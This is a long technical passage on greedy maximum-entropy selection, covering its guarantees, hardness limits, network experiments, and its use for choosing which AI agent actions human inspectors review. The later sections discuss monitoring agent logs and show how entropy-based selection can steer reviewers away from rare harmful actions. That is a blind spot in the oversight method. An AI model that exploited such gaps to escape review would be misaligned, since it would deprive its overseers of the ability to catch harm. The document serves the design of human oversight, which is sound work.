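On the five-agent chain, the middle agent's action has 1 bit of entropy on its own and 0.258 bits once the other four actions are known, so the curvature is 0.742. For two readings, the formula then guarantees 81 percent of the maximum entropy, up from 75 percent when curvature is ignored. Even the greedy run that made the unlucky choice of starting with the middle agent exceeded this guarantee, capturing 1.680 of a possible 1.875 bits, or 90 percent.

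Accounting for curvature improves the guarantee less for the logs that most need careful selection. If even one action has an exact copy elsewhere in the log, that action has no entropy once the copy is known, so the curvature is 1 and the guarantee drops back to 63 percent. This happens with the ten teams, even though greedy selection finds the best possible set there. Bian and colleagues define a narrower curvature that considers only k other actions at a time, but one exact copy among them also makes it 1.

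Sharma, Kapoor and Deshpande (2015), in *On Greedy Maximization of Entropy*, tried to explain why greedy selection usually beats its guarantee. They studied normal variables measured at points in space, with correlations that fall off rapidly with distance, and proved that the curvature is close to zero when the points are far enough apart. Greedy selection then comes close to the best entropy however many points there are. In two dimensions, their proof requires the correlation between the nearest points to be below about one in a million, although they remark that a more careful proof could allow about 0.25. Variables with correlations below one in a million are nearly independent, and since they all have the same variance in this setting, any set of k has almost the same entropy as any other. The theorem therefore does not explain good results on strongly dependent actions, and it does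 not cover discrete actions.

A result about random logs is closer to the inspection problem. *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and Sentenac, 2026) analyses the task of choosing k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. In the earlier example, this means that each of n log entries records d facts drawn at random from n independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. The joint entropy of a group of entries is then the number of different facts they record.

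In this model, greedy selection achieves more than 63 percent of the best value on average, by a constant margin, for every combination of n, d and k. In large logs it comes close to the best value if each entry records many facts, if the budget is far below n/d, where entries rarely overlap, or if the budget is far above n/d, where almost any sensible choice covers nearly everything. At some budgets in between, when each entry records two facts, greedy selection achieves at most 94 percent of the best value on average as the log grows. Real agents' actions do not overlap at random, because agents that share a prompt or a file overlap heavily, so these figures suggest what is typical but do not guarantee a result for a particular log.

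### Bounding the best set at run time

Inspectors do not have to rely on general percentages, because they can calculate a limit on the best set for their own log. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof hold for any set A, whoever chose it. As Golovin and Krause point out, they give

H(S) ≤ H(A) + the sum of the k largest values of H(i | A).

When A is empty, the upper bound is the sum of the k largest single-action entropies. On the five-agent chain, every action has 1 bit of entropy, so no pair can have more than 2 bits. The greedy pair that starts at one end has 1.875 bits, so it reaches at least 93.75 percent of the best value. Showing this doesn't require checking the other pairs.

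One can recalculate the limit after each step and keep the lowest value. For the ten teams and a budget of 20, the single entropies give a limit of 20 bits. After ten choices no remaining action adds anything, so the limit drops to the 10 bits already selected, which proves that the set is optimal. On the chain, the later limits are higher than the first, at 2.68 bits after one choice and 2.76 after two. Greedy selection already computes all the necessary gains. With lazy evaluation some of them are out of date, but the calculation remains valid because an old exact gain is still an upper limit on the current gain.

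These limits also bound the difference in residual entropy. Both sets come from the same log, so the difference between their residuals equals the difference between their joint entropies. Greedy selection on the chain can therefore leave at most 2 − 1.875 = 0.125 bits more residual entropy than the best pair. A difference in bits is more useful to report than a percentage.

The greedy result can also help judge a list chosen another way. Krause and Guestrin note that if such a list has a given fraction of the greedy set's value, it has at least 63 percent of that fraction of the best possible value. If the greedy set has 60 bits of joint entropy and a supervisor's handwritten list has 45, the list has 75 percent of the greedy value and therefore at least 47 percent of the best possible value.

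The pairwise approximation H_pair is never lower than H(A), so inspectors can safely use it in place of H(A) when computing the upper limit. They can also use pairs to bound the gains, since H(i | A) is at most H(i | j) for every j in A, and the smallest of these values is a valid limit. But using H_pair as the value of the selected set would make the selection look better than it is. For the planner with 20 workers, the pairwise total of 9.6 bits is 48 percent of the 20-bit limit from single entropies, whereas the true joint entropy is at most 6.73 bits, or under 34 percent. Sampling with inference gives a better estimate of the selected set's value.

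### What happens when a condition fails

The monotonicity proof relies on entropies never being negative, but the differential entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. For example, a response time distributed uniformly between 0 and 30 seconds has a differential entropy of 4.9 bits when measured in seconds and −1 bit when measured in minutes. If the response time is measured in minutes and is independent of the variables already in a set, adding it lowers the set's total entropy.

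Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling up all the variables until every gain is positive. Scaling adds the same amount to each gain, so greedy selection makes the same choices, but the guarantee then applies to the enlarged total. If scaling adds s bits per variable, the guarantee for the original total is weaker by up to ks/e bits, which is 7.4 bits for k = 20 readings and s = 1. Sorting response times into a few bands also avoids the problem, because the result is an ordinary discrete action.

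**Entropy rates.** When agents act over many rounds, inspectors might want to follow the agents whose behaviour adds the most new uncertainty each round. The entropy rate measures this as the uncertainty about the next round given the current one. *Information-theoretic coordinate subset and partition selection of multivariate Markov chains* (Lai and Choi, 2026) shows that the entropy rate is submodular but not monotone as a function of the set of parts of a system being followed.

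An example with two agents shows why. In each round, agent 1 copies agent 2's last choice, and agent 2 does the opposite of agent 1's last choice. All four combinations of choices are equally likely at the start. An agent's current choice alone gives no information about its next one, so the entropy rate is 1 bit for either agent alone. But the two current choices together determine both next choices, so the rate for the pair is zero.

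Lai and Choi use a modified greedy rule instead. They rewrite the entropy rate as a monotone submodular function minus a fixed cost for each item, discount the early gains, and skip any step whose discounted gain does not exceed its cost. The result is guaranteed to be at least 63 percent of the monotone part at the optimum, minus the optimum's full cost. In the two-agent case, the optimum is 1 bit, with a monotone part of 2 bits and a cost of 1, so the guarantee is only 0.26 bits. The original theorem still applies if inspectors fix the number of rounds, treat each agent's whole sequence of choices as one entry, and maximize the joint entropy of the sequences.

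The theorem does not cover greedy selection with H_pair, because H_pair is an upper bound and a set with a large upper bound may have little entropy. The loss can exceed what the theorem allows. Suppose a log holds one action from each of 100 workers, who each disagree with an unlogged planner 1 percent of the time, and 99 unrelated actions with 0.14 bits each. The budget is 100 actions. After the first worker, the pairwise method assigns each further worker 0.1403 bits, slightly more than an unrelated action, so it chooses all 100 workers. Their true joint entropy is 9.1 bits. One worker and the 99 unrelated actions have 14.9 bits, so the pairwise selection gets at most 61 percent of the best value.

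Satsangi and colleagues show how to restore a guarantee with approximate values. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound for each candidate. It discards a candidate only when its upper bound is too low to beat the best lower bound by more than a small tolerance, and spends further computation tightening the bounds of the rest. With high probability, the result is at least 63 percent of the best value, minus k times the tolerance. This works only if the bounds become tight enough to leave one candidate at each step. In tests on a camera network in a shopping mall, the method performed about as well as ordinary greedy selection with much less computation. Inspectors could use H_pair for the upper bounds but would need another method for the lower bounds.

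**Objectives with synergies.** Information about a named target may not be submodular, as the two votes and an alarm showed. Bian and colleagues extend the guarantee with a submodularity ratio, γ, which is the largest number for which the separate gains of any group of actions add up to at least γ times their gain as a group. The guaranteed share becomes (1 − e^(−cγ))/c, where c is a generalized curvature, and they prove that no better bound holds in terms of γ and c. With γ = 0.5 and c = 1, the share is 39 percent. For the votes, γ is zero because neither vote is informative alone, so the guaranteed share is also zero. Calculating γ directly means checking every group against every starting set, so γ is practical only for objectives that someone has already analysed mathematically.

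### Errors in the computed gains

If every computed gain is within ε bits of the truth, greedy selection may choose an action whose true gain is up to 2ε below the best. It can happen when the best action's gain comes out ε too low and another's comes out ε too high. Over k steps the losses add up to at most 2kε:

H(A) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × H(S) − 2kε.

With 20 readings, errors of 0.05 bits lower the guaranteed value by at most 2 bits, and errors of 0.5 bits lower it by up to 20. In the example where the best set has 90 bits, the larger error would reduce the guaranteed value from 56.9 bits to 36.9.

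For relative errors, Golovin and Krause show that if each chosen action has at least a fraction r of the largest available gain, the guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−r), which is 55 percent at r = 0.8. A relative bound suits logs in which the later gains are small, because an error of 0.05 bits hardly matters for an action that adds 1 bit but can reverse the order of actions that add 0.1 bits.

For the sampling method described earlier, Krause and Guestrin calculate how many samples a gain needs. To estimate H(i | A) within ε bits with probability at least 1 − δ, when action i has K possible values, their formula is

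N = ½ × (log₂ K / ε)² × ln(1/δ).

For a yes-or-no action, an error of 0.05 bits and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 600 samples. The inequality used in the paper's proof allows for errors in both directions, so it has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) and gives 738. With five possible values per action, the second figure rises to 3,978.

These figures cover one estimate, but choosing 20 actions from 200 takes 3,810 estimates. To have 95 percent confidence that all the estimates for yes-or-no actions are within 0.05 bits, the inspectors need 2,387 samples at each step. The number of samples needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of estimates. Fewer samples would probably be enough. In Krause and Guestrin's temperature experiment, taking more samples did not significantly increase the information gained by sets of five sensors.

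The samples come from a known probability model, so a computer can generate as many as needed. Past rounds of agents' work are scarcer, and the formula does not apply to entropies estimated directly from them. It requires estimates that are correct on average, and Satsangi and colleagues cite Liam Paninski's proof that no entropy estimator has this property for every distribution. They also cite his result that, for a joint outcome with m possible values observed over T rounds, the plug-in estimate is too low by at most log₂(1 + (m − 1)/T) bits on average. After 1,000 rounds, this limit is 0.006 bits for one action with five values. For 20 yes-or-no actions together, it is 10 bits, half their maximum possible entropy.

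Drawing more samples from the fitted model cannot correct errors in the model itself. An entropy estimate can be within 0.001 bits of the model's value even when that value is several bits from the true entropy. The sample-size formula controls the sampling error, but only more rounds or a simpler model can reduce the model's error.

### Limits that apply to every fast method

If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best value for every log. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, if they differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best value for maximum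 coverage, the problem that Balkanski and colleagues study.

Krause and Guestrin extended the result to choosing observations. They turned each element into a fair yes-or-no fact and each set into an observation that records its facts. Their theorem concerns I(U; A), the information that the chosen observations A give about hidden variables U, when the candidate observations are independent of one another given U. In their construction, U consists of the facts, which determine every observation. H(A | U) is therefore zero and the information equals the joint entropy H(A), so the same limit holds for maximum-entropy sampling with discrete actions. The entropies in the construction are easy to compute, so the difficulty comes from searching for the best set of observations.

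Other hardness results concern different tasks. The theorem of Lee, Queyranne and Ko is about finding the exact best set of normal variables, and it does not rule out good approximations. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the k observations that are most valuable for making decisions is NP^PP-complete, even on discrete polytrees, which are directed graphs with no loops when edge directions are ignored. Researchers believe NP^PP to be much harder than NP. The completeness result needs no unproved assumption, but ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm does, and P ≠ NP is enough.

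These results all concern the hardest cases. They don't rule out exact algorithms on special graphs, such as the dynamic programming method for chains, or better results on ordinary logs. But if a vendor promises 80 percent of the best joint entropy, quickly and for any log, the promise must rest on further assumptions about the log unless a central conjecture of computer science is false.

### Choosing each entry after reading the last

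The theorem compares fixed lists. Inspectors who use what they have read to decide what to open next are following a policy, a rule that specifies the next entry for every possible history of findings. The best policy is at least as good as the best fixed list, because a fixed list is itself a policy in which the findings don't affect the next choice.

Golovin and Krause extend the 63 percent guarantee to policies. Their adaptive greedy rule chooses the entry with the largest expected gain given the values seen so far. It achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best policy's expected value if the objective is adaptive monotone, meaning the expected gain is never negative, and adaptive submodular, meaning further findings never raise the expected gain of an unread entry. Adaptive submodularity requires gains to shrink for every possible finding, not just on average over the findings as ordinary submodularity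 does.

Joint entropy fails this stricter test. In the configuration file example, learning that agent 1 changed the file raises the uncertainty about agent 2. So the adaptive theorem does not cover the rule of always opening the most uncertain entry, except when the actions are independent. In that case, the findings do not affect which entry is opened next.

The number of faulty actions found also fails to be adaptive submodular as an objective. Golovin and Krause give an example with perfectly correlated items, which fits agents running from one prompt if their actions are either all faulty or all sound, with equal odds. Inspecting the first action has an expected value of 0.5, but if that action is faulty, inspecting the next has a value of 1. Without adaptive submodularity, there may be no fast policy that performs well. Golovin and Krause prove, under standard assumptions about computational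 difficulty, that in some problems a fast algorithm can fall short of the best policy by a factor almost as large as the number of items. Their hard cases resemble treasure hunts, in which some items have no value themselves but encode the location of a prize.

The guarantee holds for diagnosing an incident when inspectors have a list of equally likely explanations, each of which predicts every log entry exactly. Reading an entry eliminates the explanations that predicted something else, and the eliminated probability is adaptive submodular. For yes-or-no entries, inspectors following the greedy rule open the entry that divides the remaining explanations most evenly, which is also the one with the most entropy. With a fixed budget, the greedy rule eliminates, on average, at least 63 percent as much probability as the best policy.

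If the inspectors instead keep reading until only one of n explanations is left, Golovin and Krause show that the expected number of readings is at most (ln n + 1)² times the smallest possible. For eight explanations the factor is 9.5, although three readings are enough if each one can rule out half of the remaining explanations. They first published the bound without the square and corrected it after other researchers found a flaw in the proof.

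Agents rarely behave so predictably that one log entry rules out an explanation. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) analyses greedy policies for mutual information when observations are noisy and repeating them does not remove the noise, just as rereading a log entry does not. It proves that the greedy policy is near-optimal when the noisy observations still separate the possibilities well enough. It also gives examples in which the separation is too small and the policy fails to choose informative tests. An inspector trying to learn which prompt the agents received can therefore expect the greedy policy to work better when the possible prompts lead to clearly different actions than when they shift the probabilities only slightly.

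Reading in batches keeps part of the original guarantee and uses what the inspectors find. The inspectors choose ten entries greedily, read them, enter the values into the model, and then choose ten more. Under the updated probabilities, the joint entropy of the remaining actions is still monotone and submodular, so if the model is right, the second batch has at least 65 percent of the highest joint entropy possible for any ten of the remaining entries.

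## How greedy entropy selection has performed in tests on networks

Greedy selection can meet its 63 percent guarantee and still do no better than random choice, so experiments are needed to judge its practical value. Radicchi and Castellano ran the most direct tests, simulating four processes on networks. Other researchers have tested related rules on disease outbreaks and teams of sensors. None of these tests used agents built on language models.

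### Magnetism and epidemics on seven networks

The four processes differ in how nodes affect their neighbours:

- In the Ising model of magnetism, each node points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. A higher temperature makes its direction more random.
- In the standard epidemic model, infected nodes pass on the disease, recover, and can catch it again.
- A modified version of that epidemic model satisfies detailed balance.
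- In the independent cascade, each infected node has one chance to infect each neighbour and then recovers for good.

Radicchi and Castellano ran these processes on a 100-node tree, a 1,000-node synthetic network and five real networks: a worm's nervous system (297 nodes), US air routes (500), email contacts (1,133), political blogs (1,222) and the networks that make up the internet (6,474). They compared greedy selection with random order and with rankings by single-node entropy, degree (the number of connections) and closeness (how near a node is to all the others). They tested the degree and closeness rankings in both increasing and decreasing order.

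The results depend heavily on the process, as the air network shows. With the Ising model at temperature 1, the estimated joint entropy of the greedy set rose quickly and levelled off after about 200 of the 500 airports had been selected. Ranking airports by single-node entropy did about as well as ordering them at random, or slightly worse. At temperature 15 greedy selection had a smaller advantage, and at temperature 50 all the methods gave the same curve.

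Neighbouring nodes depend less on each other as temperature rises. Two nodes joined by a single link, with no other neighbours, share 0.473 bits of information at temperature 1 but only 0.0003 bits at temperature 50. At temperature 50, every node is almost an independent fair coin, so any two sets of nodes of the same size have nearly the same joint entropy.

At low temperature, many nodes are uncertain on their own but easy to predict from one another. Suppose 181 of 200 agents copy one fair coin and the other 19 each toss their own. Each action has 1 bit of entropy, so ranking the actions by individual entropy cannot separate them. Greedy selection of 20 actions picks one of the copied actions and all 19 independent ones, for a joint entropy of 20 bits. A random set of 20 includes only 1.9 independent actions on average, which gives an average joint entropy of 2.9 bits.

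The levelling off on the air network probably has a similar cause. At temperature 1, a node takes the opposite state from four agreeing neighbours in only about one configuration in 3,000. Such nodes add almost no entropy once a neighbour is known. Radicchi and Castellano estimated the entropies from 1,000 configurations, so they would usually have seen no exceptions for a given node. Missing these exceptions hardly affects the total, because 300 such nodes would add at most about 1.3 bits.

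*Relating biomarkers and phenotypes using dynamical trap spaces* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of a biological network. The greedy rule chose nodes to maximize mutual information with the unchosen nodes. The first nodes added close to 1 bit each, but the gain per node fell below 0.5 bits after seven nodes and below 0.01 bits after twelve.

The pairwise method assumes that the network has no loops and that the process leaves no extra dependence between nodes. The independent cascade on the air network violates both assumptions, but greedy selection still scored higher than random order and the single-node ranking. The modified epidemic model satisfies detailed balance, but its nodes were almost independent on the tree, so accounting for dependence improved the results only a little.

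### Why the best first node is not always the hub

Ranking nodes by degree or closeness was unreliable, and its success varied with the network and the settings of the process. Radicchi and Castellano used a star network, with one centre joined to many outer nodes, to show how the best node to observe can change while the network stays the same.

Suppose an independent cascade starts at one random node and spreads along each link with probability λ. The first infected node is almost always an outer node. The centre then catches the infection with probability close to λ, and any other outer node catches it with probability close to λ², because the infection has to cross two links to reach it.

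| λ | Entropy of the centre (bits) | Entropy of an outer node (bits) | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.436 | Centre |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.943 | Outer node |

The choice switches at λ = 0.618, where λ² = 1 − λ and the two entropies are equal. Above that value, the centre is infected so often that observing it reveals less.

The best first node to inspect also depends on how the cascade starts, so the network's structure alone is not enough to choose it. If each node starts infected with probability 1/2, the centre of a star with many outer nodes almost always ends up infected, so its entropy is near zero. At λ = 0.3, an outer node ends up infected with probability 0.65 and has 0.934 bits of entropy. This makes an outer node the better first choice, although the centre was better at this λ when the cascade had a single starting point.

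### The scoring problem

The main weakness of these experiments is that Radicchi and Castellano scored every selection rule with H_pair, the same approximation of joint entropy that their greedy rule maximizes. This favours greedy selection, especially when it picks nodes around an unobserved hub, where H_pair overestimates the joint entropy.

On an Ising star at temperature 1, for example, H_pair adds 0.741 bits for each outer node after the first, but the true contribution of each added node falls towards 0.527 bits as the set grows. The error can also reverse a comparison, as it did in the earlier log with 100 workers and an unlogged planner.

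The reported results also do not include how well the observed nodes predicted the unobserved ones. The gains at low temperature are plausible, because nodes then depend strongly on one another and greedy selection can exploit that, but the curves do not establish the true size of the gains.

### Predicting where an infection has spread

Tsui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward optimal disease surveillance with graph-based active learning*, simulated outbreaks on networks of locations. They tested one location at a time and directly measured how well a statistical model predicted which untested locations were infected. One of their rules for choosing the next location, node entropy, always picks the one whose predicted status is most uncertain. This is greedy entropy selection in which each result is known before the next choice.

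The score was the probability that the model ranks a random infected location above a random uninfected one. On four synthetic networks, node entropy beat random testing at every outbreak stage examined. Two other rules did not beat it at every stage. One tested neighbours of known infected locations, and the other used a different measure of model uncertainty and tended to pick locations with few connections.

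On a network dominated by hubs, node entropy did much worse than simple rankings based on connections. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to weak agreement between neighbours. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, neighbours' infection status scored 0.20 on this network and between 0.48 and 0.64 on the other three. The model relied on neighbours being alike, so both its predictions and its estimates of which locations were most uncertain were poor on this network.

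Real travel networks gave similar results. Entropy-based rules did well on mobile phone data from Italian provinces, which form distinct communities. On air traffic between countries, which has a few large hubs, testing the best-connected countries worked better with small budgets. That advantage lasted longest when only 10 percent of countries were infected. Later in an outbreak, the hubs were already infected and the uncertainty was at the edge of the network.

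On a square grid, node entropy concentrated tests along the border between infected and uninfected areas and left other areas unexplored. A rule that averaged the uncertainty of the surrounding locations predicted better with fewer than about 30 tests. The two rules did about equally well between 30 and 50 tests, and node entropy did better after that.

The two sets of results on air travel seem to conflict, but the studies used different networks, processes and scores. Radicchi and Castellano also estimated entropies from simulations of the process itself, while Tsui and colleagues used a general model of similarity between neighbours. Inspectors of AI agents would have only a fitted model, so their situation is probably closer to that of Tsui and colleagues.

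### Estimating the size of an outbreak

Mishra and colleagues call their outbreak-size problem TESTPREV. Their greedy method, GreedyMI, adds the person whose test result most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the total number infected.

This aim can have increasing returns. Suppose two people are each infected with probability 1/2, independently. The number infected has 1.5 bits of entropy. Testing the first person removes 0.5 bits, and testing the second removes the remaining 1 bit. The 63 percent guarantee therefore does not apply, and finding an efficient method with a guarantee remains an open problem.

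The experiments used independent cascades on three types of network, with at most ten tests:

| Network | Average nodes | Average edges |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law (a few nodes have many links) | 675 | 1,119 |
| Erdős–Rényi (links placed at random) | 1,000 | 24,912 |
| Contacts in a hospital intensive care unit | 879 | 3,575 |

GreedyMI did better than testing the people with the most contacts or those infected most often in simulations. When the source of the outbreak was known, testing lowered the expected standard deviation of outbreak size by 5 percent on the Erdős–Rényi networks to 80 percent on the hospital network. GreedyMI's lead over the other rules was smaller when the source was random. Mishra and colleagues did not compare GreedyMI with random testing, so these figures do not show how much better it is than choosing people at random.

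On the power-law networks, choosing people by number of contacts was nearly as good as GreedyMI, because a core of well-connected people drove the outbreaks. In the hospital, how often people were infected in the simulations was a better guide than how many contacts they had. But observing someone who is infected in almost every simulation reveals little, and observing two people who are usually infected together gives mostly the same information twice. Unlike the simple rankings, GreedyMI accounts for both problems.

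### Choosing sensors that also decide where to look

*IMAS2* (Shi, Suttle and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, tested a setting closer to teams of agents, although its agents were sensors watching a robot. The simulated robot moved on a grid of 100 squares. It was benign or hostile with equal odds and headed for a different goal in each case. The task was to choose five of nine sensors and teach each one where to look, so that their combined observations would reveal the robot's type. A sensor looking straight at the robot detected it only half the time.

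The greedy method added one sensor at a time, together with a viewing strategy. In one run, the first sensor lowered the uncertainty about the robot from 1 bit to 0.78, the second lowered it to about 0.6, and all five lowered it to 0.367. The chosen sensors stood near the goals, where the two types of robot behave differently. A separate comparison gave these results:

| Selection | Remaining entropy (bits) | Correct identifications |
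|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.493 | 86.0% |
| Largest area covered | 0.502 | 84.1% |
| Fixed group | 0.525 | 75.5% |
| Random group | 0.558 | 70.7% |

This is weak evidence for greedy selection. The random result comes from a single group of sensors, and the three alternatives learned their viewing strategies by a different method, so the table does not isolate the effect of how the sensors were chosen. Greedy selection also barely beat the group that covered the most area. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 0.24 bits for five sensors under what it describes as the same conditions, so the absolute figures are uncertain.

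Shi and colleagues show that when viewing strategies are fixed, information about the full course of events is submodular under the independence condition Krause and Guestrin used. Information about the robot's path alone is generally not submodular, because sensors that affect one another can remain dependent even when the path is known. It is submodular if each sensor also moves and observes independently of the others.

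When the method also learns the strategies, the proof of the 63 percent guarantee needs a further condition. With five sensors, each gain must be at least 5/6 of the previous one. The paper's own run does not meet this condition. The second sensor added about 0.18 bits, so the next three would have had to add at least 0.38 bits in total, but they added about 0.23. Even if the condition held, the proof would not cover learning the robot's type, because information about the type is only approximately submodular. The paper leaves a guarantee for that aim to future work.

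They also identify a problem that arises when the chosen agents can influence events. Maximizing information about the full course of events then favors strategies that make events more unpredictable. Reading a finished log avoids this problem.

### Checking greedy selection against exact answers

Greedy selection can be tested more strongly on small cases, where a computer can find the best set to compare with the greedy one. Mishra and colleagues studied such cases, in which an infection starts at one end of a line and passes to each next person with probability λ. The number infected determines exactly who is infected, so maximizing information about the total is the same as maximizing joint entropy. They found the best positions for up to four tests by searching a grid of possible spacings.

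Running greedy selection on the same line with λ = 0.9 gives the comparison below. Positions are counted from the source, and the last column shows the result of ranking people by their own entropy.

| Tests | Greedy positions | Best positions | Greedy share of best entropy | Single-node ranking's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3, 7 | 4, 11 | 96% | 79% |
| 3 | 3, 7, 14 | 3, 7, 14 | 100% | 74% |
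| 4 | 1, 3, 7, 14 | 2, 5, 9, 16 | 97% | 74% |

With two tests, greedy selection must keep position 7, which is the best choice for one test but isn't in the best pair. With three tests, position 7 is in the best set again, so choosing it first does no harm. The single-node ranking does worse because it picks neighbours in the middle of the line, whose results largely repeat each other.

For normal variables, exact checks are possible on larger problems. *Generalized Scaling for the Constrained Maximum-Entropy Sampling Problem* (Chen, Fampa and Lee, 2023) describes branch and bound as the best practical approach. This method needs upper limits on the entropy, and one way to get them is to let each variable be partly chosen, with a weight between 0 and 1, while the weights add up to k. Several versions of this relaxed problem have a single peak that a computer can find efficiently, and its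 height is at least the entropy of the best actual set of k variables.

The entropy of the greedy set is a lower limit on the maximum entropy. If it equals the upper limit, the greedy set is optimal, and if the two are close, little improvement is possible. Fampa and Lee explain that a small gap can also make it possible to prove that certain variables belong to every optimal set or to none. Branch and bound then has fewer combinations to search.

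Fampa and Lee show that the fast exact algorithm for a chain of covariances also works when the inverse of the covariance matrix forms a chain, which means the direct dependencies between variables form a chain. The algorithm extends to a few chains that meet at one variable. *New insights into the NLP-Id bound for maximum-entropy sampling* (2026) notes a family of test problems that this kind of algorithm solves in time proportional to the fifth power of the number of variables. Researchers can use such problems to measure exactly how far greedy selection falls short of the optimum.

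These upper limits rely on formulas for normal variables, so they do not apply to agents' actions. Inspectors can instead score every possible set in a small part of the dependency graph. Twenty yes-or-no actions have only 15,504 sets of five, each with 32 possible outcomes. The part they choose should include a hub with several neighbours, because H_pair is exact on a chain and testing it there would not reveal its main error.

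### Which networks reward careful selection

Strong dependence between neighbours is the first sign that greedy selection may help. On the 100-node tree, Radicchi and Castellano found that the strength of this dependence was a good indicator of how much the pairwise method improved on treating nodes as independent. The neighbour test described earlier measures this dependence directly.

Greedy selection has little to gain over random choice when strong dependence is spread evenly among agents. In the example with ten teams of 20 identical agents, a random set of 20 actions includes members of 8.9 teams on average, so it captures 8.9 of the 10 available bits. Greedy selection has far more to gain in the example with 181 copies and 19 independent agents, where random choice captures 2.9 of 20 bits. Careful selection therefore helps most when the agents within each of a few large groups behave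 alike and many smaller sources of uncertainty lie outside those groups. GreedyMI also had little to gain on the Erdős–Rényi networks, whose nodes have similar numbers of links.

The model must also capture the dependence well enough to predict unobserved nodes. It failed to do so on the hub network that Tsui and colleagues tested, where a simple ranking by connections worked better. Finally, the budget must be small compared with the number of nodes needed to explain most of the system. On the air network at temperature 1, the greedy curve was flat after about 200 airports, so further observations could add little and other methods could catch up.

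## Spending a human inspection budget across AI agents

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used maximum-entropy selection to choose the language-model agent actions that people should read. The closest work on language-model agents also places its checks greedily, but it optimizes something other than entropy and uses models as auditors. The case for using the method with human reviewers therefore rests on calculation and on separate evidence about how well people review agents' work. That evidence is also limited, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on the subject consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or of conceptual argument.

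### Sixty agents and six readings

Suppose 60 agents work in three groups of 20. In each group, a hidden cause, such as the prompt version, favours yes or no with equal probability, independently of the other groups. Each agent independently follows its group's cause 95 percent of the time. People can read six of the 60 actions.

Each group behaves like the earlier planner and its workers. Once greedy selection has chosen one member of a group, reading another member would add 0.453 bits instead of 1, so the first three choices come from three different groups. A third reading in a group would add only 0.364 bits, so the next three choices also come from three different groups, giving two readings per group.

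Six actions drawn at random miss at least one group with probability

[3 × C(40, 6) − 3 × C(20, 6)] / C(60, 6) = 0.228,

where C(n, 6) is the number of ways to choose six items from n. The subtraction corrects for draws that miss two groups, which the first term counts twice.

In a missed group, people can only guess at random, so they are wrong about each agent half the time. In a group where they have inspected one or two members, they guess each of the others wrongly 9.5 percent of the time. The members of a missed group nearly all acted alike, so someone who makes the same guess for all 20 gets about 19 right or about 19 wrong.

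| Readings in each group | Joint entropy (bits) | Expected wrong guesses among 54 unread agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 (greedy) | 4.36 | 5.1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.27 | 4.5 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 3.63 | 11.9 |
| Random draw, on average | 4.10 | 6.4 |

On average, greedy selection avoids little more than one wrong guess compared with a random draw. Its main benefit is ruling out draws that miss a group.

A different allocation gives fewer wrong guesses than the greedy one. A second reading in a group never improves the best guess about the other members. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the evidence is tied. A third reading can break the tie and lowers the error rate to 5.7 percent. Moving one reading from one group to another therefore lowers joint entropy by 0.09 bits but removes about one wrong guess in eight.

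Even the greedy set leaves 15.8 bits unresolved, and 15.5 of those come from the individual deviations of the 54 unread agents, which reading other agents cannot reveal. If the hidden causes are prompts that people can look up, it is better to use three of the six readings on the prompts. People then have a 5 percent chance of guessing wrong about each of the remaining 57 agents, an average of 2.9 wrong guesses in total.

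### What greedy selection adds to stratified sampling

Anyone who knows the three groups can use stratified sampling, drawing two agents at random from each. Members of a group are interchangeable here, so the draw has the same joint entropy as the greedy set and leaves the same expected number of wrong guesses. It needs no entropy calculations, and a reviewer can explain it in one sentence.

Greedy selection becomes worthwhile when the groups differ. Suppose agents in the first group never deviate from their cause, those in the second deviate 5 percent of the time, and those in the third 20 percent. After one reading in each group, a second reading would add no information in the first group, 0.453 bits in the second, and 0.904 bits in the third. Greedy selection puts all three remaining readings in the third group. This leaves 6.0 expected wrong guesses, compared with 7.5 for two readings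 per group. A statistician could also give more readings to the more variable groups, but would need the same estimates of how much each group varies.

The advantage should be larger when groups overlap. An agent may share its base model with one set of colleagues, its prompt with another and its tools with a third. Four models, five prompts and three sets of tools make 60 combinations, and six readings cannot cover them all. Conditional entropy gives a rule for choosing which combinations to leave out. The rule works well only if the dependence between agents is estimated accurately, and the correlations researchers have measured among agents vary with the model, the task and the shared inputs.

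A fair test of the method would therefore compare it with a sample stratified by model and prompt, since beating a random sample would show only that these groups matter.

### Rare harmful actions

Choosing entries by entropy can direct people away from the ones that matter most. An action that is harmful with probability 0.001, and otherwise routine, has 0.011 bits of entropy. A harmless coin flip has 1 bit, about as much as 88 independent actions of this kind. If a log contains 20 harmless coin flips, greedy selection can use a budget of 20 inspections on them before it reaches any action that might be harmful.

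Measured rates are lower still. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. That is fewer than one moderate-severity alert per 10,000 trajectories, and an event with probability 1 in 10,000 has 0.0015 bits of entropy.

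One reply is to redefine the variable so that each action is either harmful or harmless. The coin flip then has zero entropy, and greedy selection moves to the dangerous actions. This works only when all the harms are about equally bad. Otherwise, a 1 percent chance of a trivial mistake, which has 0.081 bits, outranks a 0.1 percent chance of a deleted database. The ranking also depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate from logs. If an action has never been harmful in 1,000 rounds, its true probability of harm could plausibly be anything up to about 0.003, so its entropy could be anything from zero to 0.029 bits.

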